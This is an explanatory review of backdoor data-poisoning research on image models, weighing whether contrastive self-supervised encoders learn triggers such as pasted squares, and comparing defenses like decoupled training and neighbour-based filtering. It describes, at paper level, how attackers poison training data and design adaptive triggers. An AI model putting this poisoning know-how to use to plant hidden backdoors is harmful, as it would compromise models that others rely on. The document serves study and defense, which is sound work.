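# Whether self-supervised pretraining on poisoned data learns backdoor triggers as features

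## Backdoors, triggers and learning without labels

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model behave normally on ordinary inputs but wrongly, in a way the attacker has chosen, on any input that contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the data-poisoning form, the attacker only alters some of the training data, and somebody else trains the model on it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack for neural networks. One of its examples is a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever the stop sign had a special sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1%, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have caught the problem.

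Attacks of this kind depend on labels. The attacker gives the marked images a wrong label, and the network learns to predict it. But image models can also get most of their training from unlabelled images, where a trigger's effect is much less obvious. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, concluded that a network trained without labels groups each marked image with others of its true class, and that discarding the labels early on therefore blocks the backdoor. However, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, planted working backdoors through unlabelled images.

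### A small poisoned data set

One of the attacks that Huang and colleagues tested uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The attacker pastes a 2×2 square, which covers four of an image's 1,024 pixels, onto 5% of the training images (2,500 of them) and changes their labels to class 3, which is "cat" in the data set's usual numbering. Huang and colleagues then trained an ordinary classifier on the full training set, in which some trucks, frogs and ships were now labeled as cats. It classified 94.92% of clean test images correctly, and it classified 100% of the test images with the square as cats.

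This is because the square is the only thing in a picture of a truck that helps to predict "cat", and it does so every time.

The true class of an image is what the image really shows. The target class, here "cat", is the one the attacker wants. A poisoned image is a training image that carries the trigger, while a triggered image is any image that carries it, above all a test image that somebody uses to set the backdoor off. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned images divided by the number of all training images. The attack success rate leaves out test images that show the target class anyway:

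$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[\,C(G(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is a test image, $y$ its true class, $G(x)$ the same image with the trigger added, $C$ the trained classifier and $y_t$ the target class.

Whether an attack success rate is low depends partly on the classifier's accuracy. A classifier that guessed at random would send 10% of triggered images to the target class on CIFAR-10, and 1% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. An accurate classifier that ignores the trigger should send fewer. If it errs on 5% of images and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10, its attack success rate is about 0.6%. A 10% rate on CIFAR-10 could therefore reflect random guessing in a poor classifier, but it would be well above the expected rate for an accurate one. The safest comparison is with a model whose training data contained no triggers, and Saha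 and colleagues trained such models for this purpose.

The CIFAR-10 attack above uses dirty-label poisoning, in which the poisoned images come from outside the target class and have false labels. Anyone inspecting the training set may notice a truck labeled "cat". In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) asked whether an attacker could succeed without false labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged.

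Simply adding a trigger to correctly labelled images of the target class mostly fails against a supervised classifier. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, Turner and colleagues got attack success above 50% for only one choice of class. A cat with a square on it is still easy to recognise as a cat, so the network can classify it without using the square. They therefore made the images harder to classify before adding the trigger, either by blending them towards another class with a generative model or by adding an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels optimised to confuse a classifier. This leaves the trigger as the easiest clue to the class. Huang and colleagues used the perturbation method on a quarter of one CIFAR-10 class, a poisoning rate of 2.5%, and attack success passed 99%.

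Dirty-label and clean-label poisoning differ even without labels, because they put the trigger on different images. According to *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023), dirty-label attacks pick images from all classes, while clean-label attacks pick them only from the target class. If the target class is cats and the trigger is a square, the first attack leaves the square on assorted photographs, and the second leaves it only on photographs of cats. Li and colleagues also used a trigger that, instead of adding a square, raises the strength of a chosen frequency in the image, which spreads the change across the whole image.

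### How contrastive learning works

An image classifier has two parts. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the classifier head turns the features into a class. Supervised training fits both parts to the labels at once. Self-supervised learning trains only the encoder, on a task made from the images alone. In contrastive learning, that task is to recognise that two altered copies came from the same image. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the contrastive method that Huang and colleagues used.

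Training proceeds in batches of $N$ images. The program makes two views of every image, each by a fresh random augmentation: it crops a piece and resizes it, sometimes flips it, distorts the colours and blurs the result. That gives $2N$ views. The encoder $f$ turns each view $\tilde{x}_i$ into features $h_i = f(\tilde{x}_i)$. A second, much smaller network, the projection head $g$, turns the features into a shorter vector $z_i = g(h_i)$, typically of 128 numbers. The loss works on these short vectors. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, a positive pair, it is

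$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\right)}$$

Chen and colleagues call this loss NT-Xent, for normalised temperature-scaled cross entropy. Here $\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = u^\top v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]}$ is 1 when $k$ differs from $i$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum skips the comparison of a view with itself. The sum includes the positive pair and the $2(N-1)$ views of other images, called negatives. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Training adjusts $f$ and $g$ to reduce the average loss over all positive pairs, with each pair taken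 in both orders.

In a batch of 512 images, the size Huang and colleagues used, each view has 1,022 negatives. The similarities in this example are made up, and $\tau$ is 0.1. If all similarities are equal, the loss is $\ln 1023$, or about 6.93. If the two views of one image have similarity 0.9 and every negative has 0.5, the loss is 2.98, and if the negatives drop to 0.1, it is 0.29. With $\tau$ at 1, those last similarities would give a loss of 6.13. Training therefore lowers the loss both by pulling the two views of an image together and by pushing the views of other images away.

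The augmentations determine which clues a model can use to match two views of an image. Chen and colleagues note that with cropping alone, two crops of one photograph have much the same colours, so a colour histogram is enough to match them. They add colour distortion to prevent this.

The formula has no term for classes, so photographs of two different cats count as negatives, just like photographs of a cat and a truck. Even so, a linear classifier on SimCLR features reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, as good as a standard network (a ResNet-50) trained with labels throughout. The loss has no term for triggers either, and whether the encoder learns to represent cats or triggers depends on what helps it match views.

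Two other methods often come up alongside SimCLR. He, Fan and colleagues introduced MoCo in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019). It takes its negatives from a queue of vectors from recent batches, computed by a second encoder whose weights slowly follow those of the first. BYOL, introduced in *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), uses no negatives. It trains one network, with an extra predictor on top, to match the output that a slow-moving average of the same network gives for the other view.

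After pretraining with SimCLR, the user discards the projection head, freezes the encoder and trains a classifier head, often a single linear layer, on the features of labelled images. The source of those labels matters a good deal. Saha and colleagues trained the head on a small set of clean, correctly labelled images, 1% or 10% of the training set. Huang and colleagues first trained it on the whole poisoned set, including the false labels.

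### Three meanings of "learning the trigger"

Saying that an encoder has learned the trigger as a feature can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. Suppose the target class is "cat" and the encoder receives a test image of a truck with the trigger square on it.

In the weakest sense, learning the trigger means that it can be detected from the features. The triggered truck's features are still close to those of other trucks, but they also contain information about the square. To test this, one trains a small classifier on the frozen features to tell triggered images from clean ones, then tries it on new images. With equal numbers of each, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Beating that is fairly weak evidence, because features can hold plenty of information that played no part in training. The same test should therefore also be run on the features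 of an encoder trained without the trigger. It should also compare images of the same class, such as triggered trucks with clean trucks.

The features may instead put triggered images in their own cluster, so that the truck is grouped with triggered frogs and ships rather than with other trucks. Clustering algorithms look for such groups, and the silhouette score measures how distinct they are. For one image, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. It approaches 1 for a tight group far from everything else, is about 0 when groups are barely separated, and is negative when they overlap.

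The triggered truck may instead land among clean cats. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement and measure it with nearest neighbours. They make a pool of 800 images from each class plus 800 poisoned images, take 1,000 further clean images of the target class, and find each one's nearest neighbours in the pool. The entanglement ratio is the share of those neighbours that are poisoned. On CIFAR-10 the pool has eleven equal groups, so the ratio would be about 9% if all the groups were evenly mixed. If the target class were separate from the other clean classes but indistinguishable from the poisoned images, the ratio would be about 50%.

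Poisoned images can mislead here because, under clean-label poisoning, they really are cats, so an encoder that ignored the square would also place them among the cats. Triggered images from other classes make a better test, and the attack success rate is measured on them.

Attack success also depends on the classifier head and the labels used to train it. If triggered images form a tight cluster some way from every class, the head might classify them as "cat", "ship" or anything else, depending on where it draws its boundaries. A low attack success rate is therefore good news for the user of that classifier, but rather weak evidence that the encoder has ignored the trigger.

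### What t-SNE plots can show

Both Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues support their accounts with t-SNE plots. t-SNE reduces features with hundreds of dimensions to points in two dimensions, and it tends to place images with similar features near each other. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows that the sizes of clusters in these plots are meaningless and that the distances between clusters may be too. At one setting, t-SNE plotted 500 points of random noise as pronounced clumps.

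Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) supported the warning with theorems in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. They proved that for any data set with well-separated clusters, another data set has exactly the same possible t-SNE plots but arbitrarily little separation, as measured by silhouette score. This is because adding one constant to all the squared distances between points leaves t-SNE's output unchanged.

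t-SNE can also hide real separation between groups, which matters at least as much here. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. The frauds were outliers in the original data, and a simpler projection (principal component analysis) kept most of them apart, but t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. Poisoned images are also a small minority, so a t-SNE plot that shows them scattered among their true class does not rule out features that set them apart.

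The proper uses of t-SNE are not quite settled. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and judged t-SNE suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for judging distances or how well classes separate. The fraud example is a strong reason to be more cautious about using it to find outliers.

The plots also depend on which points are drawn. Huang and colleagues plotted 10% of the clean images for both kinds of network, but they plotted all the poisoned images for the supervised networks and only 30% of them for the self-supervised ones. The two sets of plots therefore differ in their proportion of poisoned points as well as in how the encoder was trained.

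## The view that label-free features keep triggered images with their true class

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why an encoder trained without labels should not learn a trigger. The first is that, in supervised training, the labels cause the network to group triggered images together. To fit the label "cat" on trucks, frogs and ships marked with the square, the network learns to recognize the square, moves the features of these images closer together and ties them to the target class. Without labels, the network no longer has this reason to group them.

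The second reason is augmentation. Huang and colleagues argue that SimCLR's strong augmentations damage the trigger too badly for the encoder to learn it. (Moving the square, or changing its size from one pixel to 4×4, made little difference to their final results.)

These reasons lead to different predictions. If false labels were the only cause, an encoder trained without labels would ignore even a trigger that survived augmentation intact. If augmentation's damage to the trigger also matters, an attacker could make the attack work by choosing a trigger that better withstands augmentation.

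### The feature-space experiment

To see where poisoned images fall in feature space, Huang and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with two attacks, both targeting class 3. The BadNets attack adds the 2×2 square to images and gives them false labels. The label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues adds the same square to adversarially perturbed images of the target class. On each poisoned data set, Huang and colleagues trained one ResNet-18, a standard image network, with labels for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and another with SimCLR for 1,000 epochs. They then used t-SNE to plot the features from the encoder's last block.

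The poisoned images formed a separate cluster in the supervised networks under both attacks, but lay close to images of their true class in the SimCLR networks. Huang and colleagues concluded that self-supervised learning gives a "purified" feature extractor even when the training set contains poisoned images.

For BadNets, this is reasonable evidence. At the poisoning rate of the main experiments, the 30% of poisoned images in the SimCLR plot would be 750 points, enough to make a tight cluster visible. The features could still contain subtler traces of the square that the plot doesn't show. The experiment also can't separate the two reasons, because the supervised networks had both labels and milder augmentation (mainly cropping and flipping).

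The label-consistent plot is much less informative. Its poisoned images are cats, so they could lie near other cats whether or not the encoder had learned the square. Li and colleagues drew a similar plot for an attack designed for contrastive learning, in which only images of the target class carry the trigger. Those poisoned images also overlapped heavily with clean images of their class, but Li and colleagues took the overlap as a sign of how the backdoor works. The attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with SimCLR on CIFAR-10.

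### The three-stage defense

Huang and colleagues built a defense on their finding. They call the defense decoupling because it trains the encoder and the classifier head separately. In the first stage, SimCLR trains the encoder on all the images without labels for 100 epochs. In the second, the encoder stays frozen while the head trains for ten epochs on all the images with their given labels, including the false ones. If a triggered truck's features lie among those of other trucks, the head will fit the label "cat" poorly and the image will have a high loss. The defense therefore keeps labels only for the 50% of images with the lowest loss. The third stage fine-tunes the whole network with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that uses the remaining labels and predicts labels for the other images. The defense repeats the filtering after every epoch of this stage.

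Huang and colleagues tested the defense on the BadNets, label-consistent, Blended and WaNet attacks. Blended mixes a faint picture (of Hello Kitty, on CIFAR-10) into the whole image, and WaNet slightly warps the image as its trigger. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 100% to 0.96% for BadNets, from 98.25% to 1.73% for Blended and from 98.64% to 0.39% for WaNet. Accuracy on clean images fell by two or three percentage points. On a 30-class subset of ImageNet, the success rates of the same three attacks fell from between 90% and 96% to below 0.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Huang and colleagues' released code comes with similar CIFAR-10 figures, 0.88% for BadNets and 0.31% for Blended.

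Replacing SimCLR with MoCo v2 or BYOL in the first stage did not seem to matter, as attack success stayed between 0.17% and 1.30% across all four attacks. Huang and colleagues expected this because they think any self-supervised method that places visually similar images near each other will group poisoned images with their true classes. However, these figures come from the complete defense, so they don't show that the three encoders encode the trigger in the same way.

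### Checking labels against neighbours

A second group reached the same view from a different direction. Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, start with a simple linear classifier. It gives an image $x$ the score $w_c \cdot x$ for each class $c$ and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose the attacker adds a pattern $\Delta$ to an image of class $s$ and labels it as the target class $t$. If the trained classifier fits that false label with a margin of at least $\tau$, then

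$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot(x + \Delta) \geq \tau$$

If it would also classify the clean image correctly by the same margin, then

$$(w_s - w_t)\cdot x \geq \tau$$

Adding the two gives

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot \Delta \geq 2\tau$$

The trigger has to outweigh everything in the picture that points to the true class by at least $\tau$. For example, if the rest of a picture favours "truck" over "cat" by 3 and $\tau$ is 1, the trigger must favour "cat" by at least 4. The first inequality holds only because the attacker changed the label, so without labels the argument gives no reason for the trigger to become so strong.

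Wang and colleagues hypothesise that a self-supervised encoder will give $x$ and $x + \Delta$ similar features because the trigger $\Delta$ is small. But the trigger could still have an effect, since their own linear example shows that a small change in pixels can greatly change the output if the weights amplify it. Whether a contrastive encoder's weights amplify the trigger depends on the contrastive loss, which the linear example does not include.

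Their experiments are more persuasive. They poisoned 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, taking them from outside the target class and relabelling them, and then trained a SimCLR encoder on the whole set for 1,000 epochs. For each image, they found the most common label among its 2,500 nearest neighbours in feature space, and rejected the image if its own label was different. This removed 96.8% of the poisoned images and kept 88.95% of the clean ones. Another score, based on an image's average similarity to each class, did about as well (97.1% and 89.14%).

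This is better evidence than a t-SNE plot, because it uses the original features and gives a number. If triggered images had merged with the target class, their neighbours would have voted for the false label and nearly all the triggered images would have been kept. A single isolated cluster also looks unlikely, because each poisoned image would then have had 999 poisoned neighbours with the target label, and that label would usually win unless most of the other 1,501 neighbours came from one class. The vote could easily miss subtler clustering, though. If triggered trucks formed a small, tight group beside the clean trucks, the clean trucks would outvote them, and the program would reject the triggered ones just as it would if the encoder had ignored the trigger.

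The result also depends on the kind of label-free features. When Wang and colleagues replaced SimCLR with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, the filter kept only 22% of the clean images. It still removed about 95% of the poisoned ones, but largely because it rejected most images, clean or poisoned.

After filtering, Wang and colleagues take the rejected images whose class they can predict with enough confidence, relabel them with that class, and put them back. They then train a new classifier on the cleaned data. With voting and relabelling together, attack success fell from 98.4% to 4.2% for BadNets and from 99.9% to 4.2% for a blended patch. For a faint chessboard pattern it fell from 99.9% to 2.6%, and for WaNet from 67.6% to 3.6%.

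### What the low attack success rates measure

Such low attack success rates depend heavily on the steps that follow the encoder, so they don't measure the encoder alone. Wang and colleagues tried their steps separately on the BadNets data, using SimCLR features each time. Filtering alone left attack success at 68.9%, because the 32 or so poisoned images that got through were enough to plant a backdoor in the new classifier. Relabelling alone left it at 79.8%. With the same kind of features, attack success can be 4% or 69%, depending on what the defender does next.

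The defense of Huang and colleagues has the same complication, because it filters and fine-tunes after training the encoder. Even before those steps, though, a classifier head trained on the frozen encoder with all the false labels had attack success of only about 5% to 12%. The second stage, which kept the labels on half of the training set, gives a more direct sign that the encoder grouped triggered images with their true class. Of 2,500 poisoned images, that half contained 8 for BadNets, 6 for Blended and 38 for WaNet, where a random half would have contained about 1,250. For the label-consistent attack, it contained 13 of 1,250. Those images had correct labels, so the filter can't have caught them through a mismatch between image and label. Huang and colleagues point to the adversarial perturbation, which makes the images resemble other classes to a network.

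Other groups have had mixed results with the defense. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, reran it with the same target class and poisoning rates, testing six attacks on each of three datasets (CIFAR-10, the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB and a subset of ImageNet). Attack success was below 1% in 13 of the 18 cases, but 99.9% or 100% in four. One of these four was the Blended attack on ImageNet, for which Huang and colleagues had reported 0.16%. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, used a higher poisoning rate, 10% for most attacks, and got much worse results. Both groups were proposing rival defenses, but Gao and colleagues also confirmed most of the original successes.

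The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The input-aware attack, which Huang and colleagues did not include in their main tests, generates a different trigger for each image.

| Attack | No defense, Huang and colleagues | Defended, Huang and colleagues | Defended, Gao and colleagues | Defended, Zhao and Wressnegger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 0.96% | 0.8% | 14.65% |
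| Blended | 98.25% | 1.73% | 0.7% | 99.91% |
| WaNet | 98.64% | 0.39% | 0% | 15.27% |
| Label-consistent | 99.33% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Input-aware | – | – | 100% | 83.23% |

A high poisoning rate could explain why the defense sometimes fails. Huang and colleagues found that their defense still worked at a rate of 20%, but Wang and colleagues found that it failed against the chessboard pattern as they added more poisoned images, with attack success close to 100%.

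Two competing explanations for the failures have different implications for the encoder. Gao and colleagues blame the second stage, in which the head trains on all the false labels. A head on a frozen encoder can only attach the target label to information already in the features, so if this explanation is right, the trigger was still detectable in the supposedly purified features. Wang and colleagues blame the repeated filtering in the third stage. A few poisoned images pass as clean, the network learns the trigger from them during fine-tuning, and the next round of filtering lets more through. In that case the original encoder could have been fine. Neither group tested its explanation by measuring the encoder on its own.

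The worst results came from Tiny-ImageNet, where all six attacks that Zhao and Wressnegger tested had a 100% success rate. Under BadNets, 19.91% of the images that kept their labels carried the trigger, so the filter had missed nearly every poisoned image. They say the clean images were hard to learn, so their losses overlapped with those of the poisoned images. Class sizes may have made this worse. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each, and 10% poisoning adds about 10,000 images to the target class. A classifier head could reduce its loss on all of them by favouring that class, even if it learned nothing about the trigger. These failures count against the defense, but they are only weak evidence that the encoder learned the trigger.

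### Attacks that anticipate the defense

Huang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, one designed by somebody who knows about the defense. Their imagined attacker has the whole clean data set and uses it to train an encoder $f$ of the same kind as the defender's. The attacker then looks for a pattern $p$ that puts triggered images in a cluster of their own:

$$\min_p \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x} d\big(f(G_p(x)),\, m_p\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d\big(m_p,\, m_i\big)$$

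The first sum runs over the $M$ images chosen for poisoning, and $G_p(x)$ is image $x$ with the pattern added. Here $m_p$ is the average of the triggered images' features, $m_i$ is the average for the clean images in class $i$, $K$ is the number of classes, and $d$ is Euclidean distance. The first term pulls the triggered images' features together, and the second pushes them as a group away from those of the ordinary classes. The pattern could cover the entire 32×32-pixel image.

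Without a defense, this attack succeeded 99.70% of the time. With the defense, it succeeded 1.02% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 93.21%. Huang and colleagues think the defense most likely works because the attacker fitted the pattern to one particular encoder, and the pattern doesn't have the same effect on the new encoder that the defender trains from a different random start.

This explanation is plausible, but it concerns a rather special kind of attack, in which the attacker works out in advance how an encoder trained on clean images will respond to the pattern and hopes the defender's encoder will respond the same way. An attack can instead rely on the defender's encoder learning the pattern during training, because the pattern recurs in the training data. Such an attack needs no copy of the encoder, and a new random initialization hinders it much less.

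Wang and colleagues tested a more threatening attacker, who again trains a substitute encoder but then designs a patch that moves triggered images as close as possible to the average features of the target class. Against the neighbour vote with relabelling, a 3×3 patch succeeded 9.1% of the time and an 11×11 patch, which covers about 12% of the image, succeeded 33.4% of the time. Against the version with the similarity score, the larger patch succeeded 37.9% of the time. The patches partly transferred to an encoder the attacker had never seen, so a defender cannot count on transfer failing, at least with large patches.

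### The attacks that the experiments left out

None of the attacks in the main experiments was designed for self-supervised learning. Huang and colleagues knew of three papers on such attacks but excluded them, arguing that the attacker has to control parts of training other than the data, such as the loss. In their threat model, the attacker can change the training set in any way but can't change anything else.

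That reason is correct for one of the three papers. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes an attacker who takes a clean, already trained encoder, retrains it with a loss designed to plant a backdoor, and distributes it. The attacker has full control of the retraining, so a defense that trains its own encoder from scratch is not exposed to this attack.

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis consider an attacker who only adds a small number of examples to the training data. They trained CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, on 3 million captioned pictures. With 300 of these pictures (0.01%) poisoned, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time when the model classified images directly from text descriptions. This attack could reasonably be left out of a discussion of label-free features, because it reveals little about learning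 from images alone. The attacker pairs the trigger with captions that mention the target class, and such captions work much like labels.

The reason is also wrong for the attack by Saha and colleagues, the most relevant of the three. Their attacker pastes a patch onto images of one category and posts them on the web, where someone may collect them as training data. That person then trains an encoder with an ordinary method such as MoCo v2 or BYOL. The images have no captions and the attacker cannot change the loss, so the attack fits the threat model of Huang and colleagues exactly.

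The omission matters because in the BadNets, Blended and WaNet experiments, the poisoned images come from many classes and only the false label connects the trigger with the target, so discarding the labels removes the connection. Saha and colleagues put the trigger on one class only, so the connection is in the images themselves and remains without the labels. The filter would probably not help much either. If the attacker left the labels correct and did not perturb the images, the classifier head could fit these images as easily as clean ones, and their low loss would keep them in the trusted half of the data. The defense would then depend almost entirely on whether the encoder had learned the trigger in the first stage.

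## The view that a repeated trigger is learned without any label

Saha and colleagues put the trigger on only one class, so an encoder could learn to associate the trigger with that class without seeing a label. Their study is therefore the strongest case for the view that encoders learn a repeated pattern as a feature.

### The experiment

The main experiments use ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training images, or roughly 1,300 per class. The trigger is a coloured square, made by enlarging a random 4×4 grid of colours to 50×50 pixels and blending the colours. It covers about 5% of a standard 224×224 image. Saha and colleagues picked a target class, pasted the square at random positions on half of its training images (about 650, a poisoning rate of 0.5%) and left all other images unchanged. They did this for ten target classes, including Rottweiler, tabby cat, ambulance and gas mask,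 each with a different square.

They then trained a ResNet-18 encoder without labels, using MoCo v2, BYOL or MSF. MSF (mean shift) extends BYOL by pulling a view towards the other view of the same image and also towards that view's nearest neighbours among other images. For comparison, they trained encoders the same way on data without the square.

The classifier head was a single linear layer, trained on 1% of the training set with correct labels, or about 13 images per class. None of these images contained the square, so the head could not have learned to link it to the target class, and any such link must come from the encoder. The experiments of Huang and colleagues do not rule out the head as the source, because they trained it on the false labels.

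For the test, Saha and colleagues pasted the square onto every validation image and counted false positives, the images from other classes that the head assigned to the target class. The attack success rate is this count divided by 4,950, the total number of validation images in the 99 other classes at 50 per class. The table shows averages over the ten pairs of class and square, and includes results for a second set of heads trained on 10% of the labels.

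| Method | Labels used for the head | False positives, encoder trained on clean data | False positives, encoder trained on poisoned data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 1% | 22.8 | 461.1 | 9.3% |
| BYOL | 1% | 15.4 | 1,442.3 | 29.1% |
| MSF | 1% | 13.0 | 830.2 | 16.8% |
| MoCo v2 | 10% | 18.9 | 605.9 | 12.2% |
| BYOL | 10% | 16.9 | 1,872.2 | 37.8% |
| MSF | 10% | 14.2 | 1,491.4 | 30.1% |

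The clean encoders' counts correspond to rates of 0.3% to 0.5%. The first three clean averages seem to cover only five of the ten classes. Over all ten, they would be about 17 to 32, which makes no important difference. Poisoning did not reduce accuracy on images without the square. With MoCo v2 and 1% of the labels, accuracy on these images was 49.9% for the clean encoder and 50.1% for the poisoned one.

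Training the head on ten times as many clean labels made the attack stronger for all three methods. This is good evidence that the false positives come from the features and not just from a badly trained head.

The attack needs a fair number of poisoned images. With MoCo v2, false positives averaged 1,683 (34%) at a poisoning rate of 1%, at which every training image of the target class is poisoned. At 0.05%, or about 65 images, they were close to the level without poisoning. In the first version of the paper, Saha and colleagues poisoned the whole target class and trained the head on all the labels. The BYOL model then classified 4,588 of the 4,950 triggered images (93%) as Rottweilers. But that training data contains no Rottweilers without the square, so the experiments at 0.5% are a harder and more realistic test.

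Saha and colleagues also attacked MoCo v2 on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. They put the square on all the Rottweiler images, which made up only 0.1% of the training set, and Rottweiler false positives rose from 52 to 1,013. That is just 2% of the validation images from other classes, but it understates the effect, because the five classes with the most false positives were all dog breeds, with Dobermans first and Rottweilers fifth. In another test, they put the square on a tenth of the images in each of ten cat classes, from Persian cats to jaguars, and five of the ten classes with the most false positives were cats. The encoder seems to have linked the square with dogs or cats in general at least as much as with one particular class.

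### Triggered images in feature space

Saha and colleagues made t-SNE plots of 500 clean validation images from ten classes and 50 triggered images from the same ten. The triggered images gathered near the target class when the encoder was poisoned, but spread almost evenly across the plot when it was clean.

The two plots make a better comparison than those of Huang and colleagues because they use the same kinds of points in the same proportions and differ only in the encoder's training data. Most of the triggered images also come from classes other than the target, so their content can't explain why they sit next to the target class. However, distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot may mean nothing, and the false positives are much firmer evidence that the images moved towards the target class. The BYOL plot also shows a favourable case, the gas mask class, on which Saha and colleagues'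 attack on BYOL worked best.

### Why the encoder might learn the square

Saha and colleagues think the square gives the encoder an easy way to match views. Two random crops of a photograph of a Rottweiler can look very different, since one may show the head and the other the legs. The square is rigid and looks much the same wherever it appears. When both crops contain it, detecting the square helps match them, so training produces a detector for it. Because the square appears only on Rottweilers, the encoder also learns it as part of their usual context. At test time, the detector responds so strongly to a square on a truck that the truck itself has little effect on the encoder's output.

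Some of their other results fit this explanation. Methods that don't match two views produced far fewer false positives, and putting the square on images from random classes did much less damage, even with ten times as many poisoned images.

Still, this explanation accounts better for why the encoder would detect the square than for why it would place triggered trucks near clean Rottweilers. An encoder that detects the square could just as well put every image containing it in a separate cluster. Li and colleagues later addressed this gap by proposing that the encoder learns both the trigger, which links the poisoned images to each other, and their ordinary content, which links them to clean images of the target class. On this account, a trigger can be too strong as well as too weak. If it is so prominent that the encoder neglects the dog, the poisoned images lose their connection to other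 images of dogs.

### Must both views contain the trigger?

Saha and colleagues gave a different explanation in the first version of their paper. They argued that cropping often leaves the square in one view and cuts it out of the other. Training still pulls the two views together, which ties the square to the dog in the other view.

Saha and colleagues later tested this idea on MoCo v2 and gave it up. For each poisoned image, they took one view, chosen at random, from the version with the square and the other from the version without it. If such one-sided pairs made the attack work, it should have worked at least as well as before. Instead, average false positives fell from 461 to 52, a rate of about 1%. The researchers then also pasted the square onto 0.5% of the training images, from random classes and in both views, to encourage the encoder to learn what the square looks like. False positives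 stayed low, at 47.

This makes sense if the encoder learns the square by matching views. When only one view in a pair contains the square, the easiest way to match them is to ignore it and use the dog.

A weakness of the test is that it also halves the number of views that contain the square, but this probably explains only part of the drop. Halving the share of poisoned images from 1% to 0.5% had cut false positives by 73%, and a 73% cut here would leave about 126, well above 52.

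Pairs in which only one crop contains the trigger can plant a backdoor in some circumstances. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, used composite images that place the trigger apart from an object of the target class. Two crops of such an image can separate them, with the trigger in one and the object in the other. The encoder can't match these crops by ignoring the trigger, because the first contains little else. The attack succeeded 96.2% of the time against MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100. In a related test, Zhang and colleagues kept the two crops close together, so that they rarely separated the trigger from the object, and the success rate fell from 89.9% to 0.9%.

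Saha and colleagues, by contrast, paste the square onto a picture of the target class, so a crop that contains the square usually contains some of the dog too. Their control shows that one-sided pairs aren't the main reason their own attack works, but it doesn't rule out using such pairs in other attacks on contrastive learning. Zhang and colleagues' attack isn't always reliable, either. When Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried it on CIFAR-10 in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, it did no better than chance with any of four training methods.

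### How much the results vary

The averages combine very different results for different classes. With 1% of the labels, BYOL's false positives ranged from 289 for vacuum cleaner (6%) to 3,682 for gas mask (74%), and MoCo v2's from 96 for pickup truck (2%) to 1,480 for tabby cat (30%). MSF's ranged from 14 for Rottweiler, no more than a clean encoder produces, to 2,520 for ambulance (51%). Because Saha and colleagues gave each class its own square, it is impossible to tell from their results whether the class or the square caused these differences.

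In the MSF experiment with Rottweiler, poisoning made the encoder much more sensitive to the square. Adding the square to the validation images lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points with the poisoned encoder, compared with 5 points with the clean one. Hardly any of the extra mistakes were Rottweilers, so the encoder apparently learned the trigger without learning the link to Rottweiler that the attacker wanted.

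Luck in training also matters. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the original study, repeated the attack with the same ten classes and squares. With BYOL, false positives rose from 289 in the original study to 3,210 for vacuum cleaner, and fell from 1,823 to 356 for laptop. MoCo v2 was more consistent. Tabby cat and American lobster had the most false positives in both studies, and ambulance and pickup truck had the fewest, so the choice of class or square seems to matter for that method.

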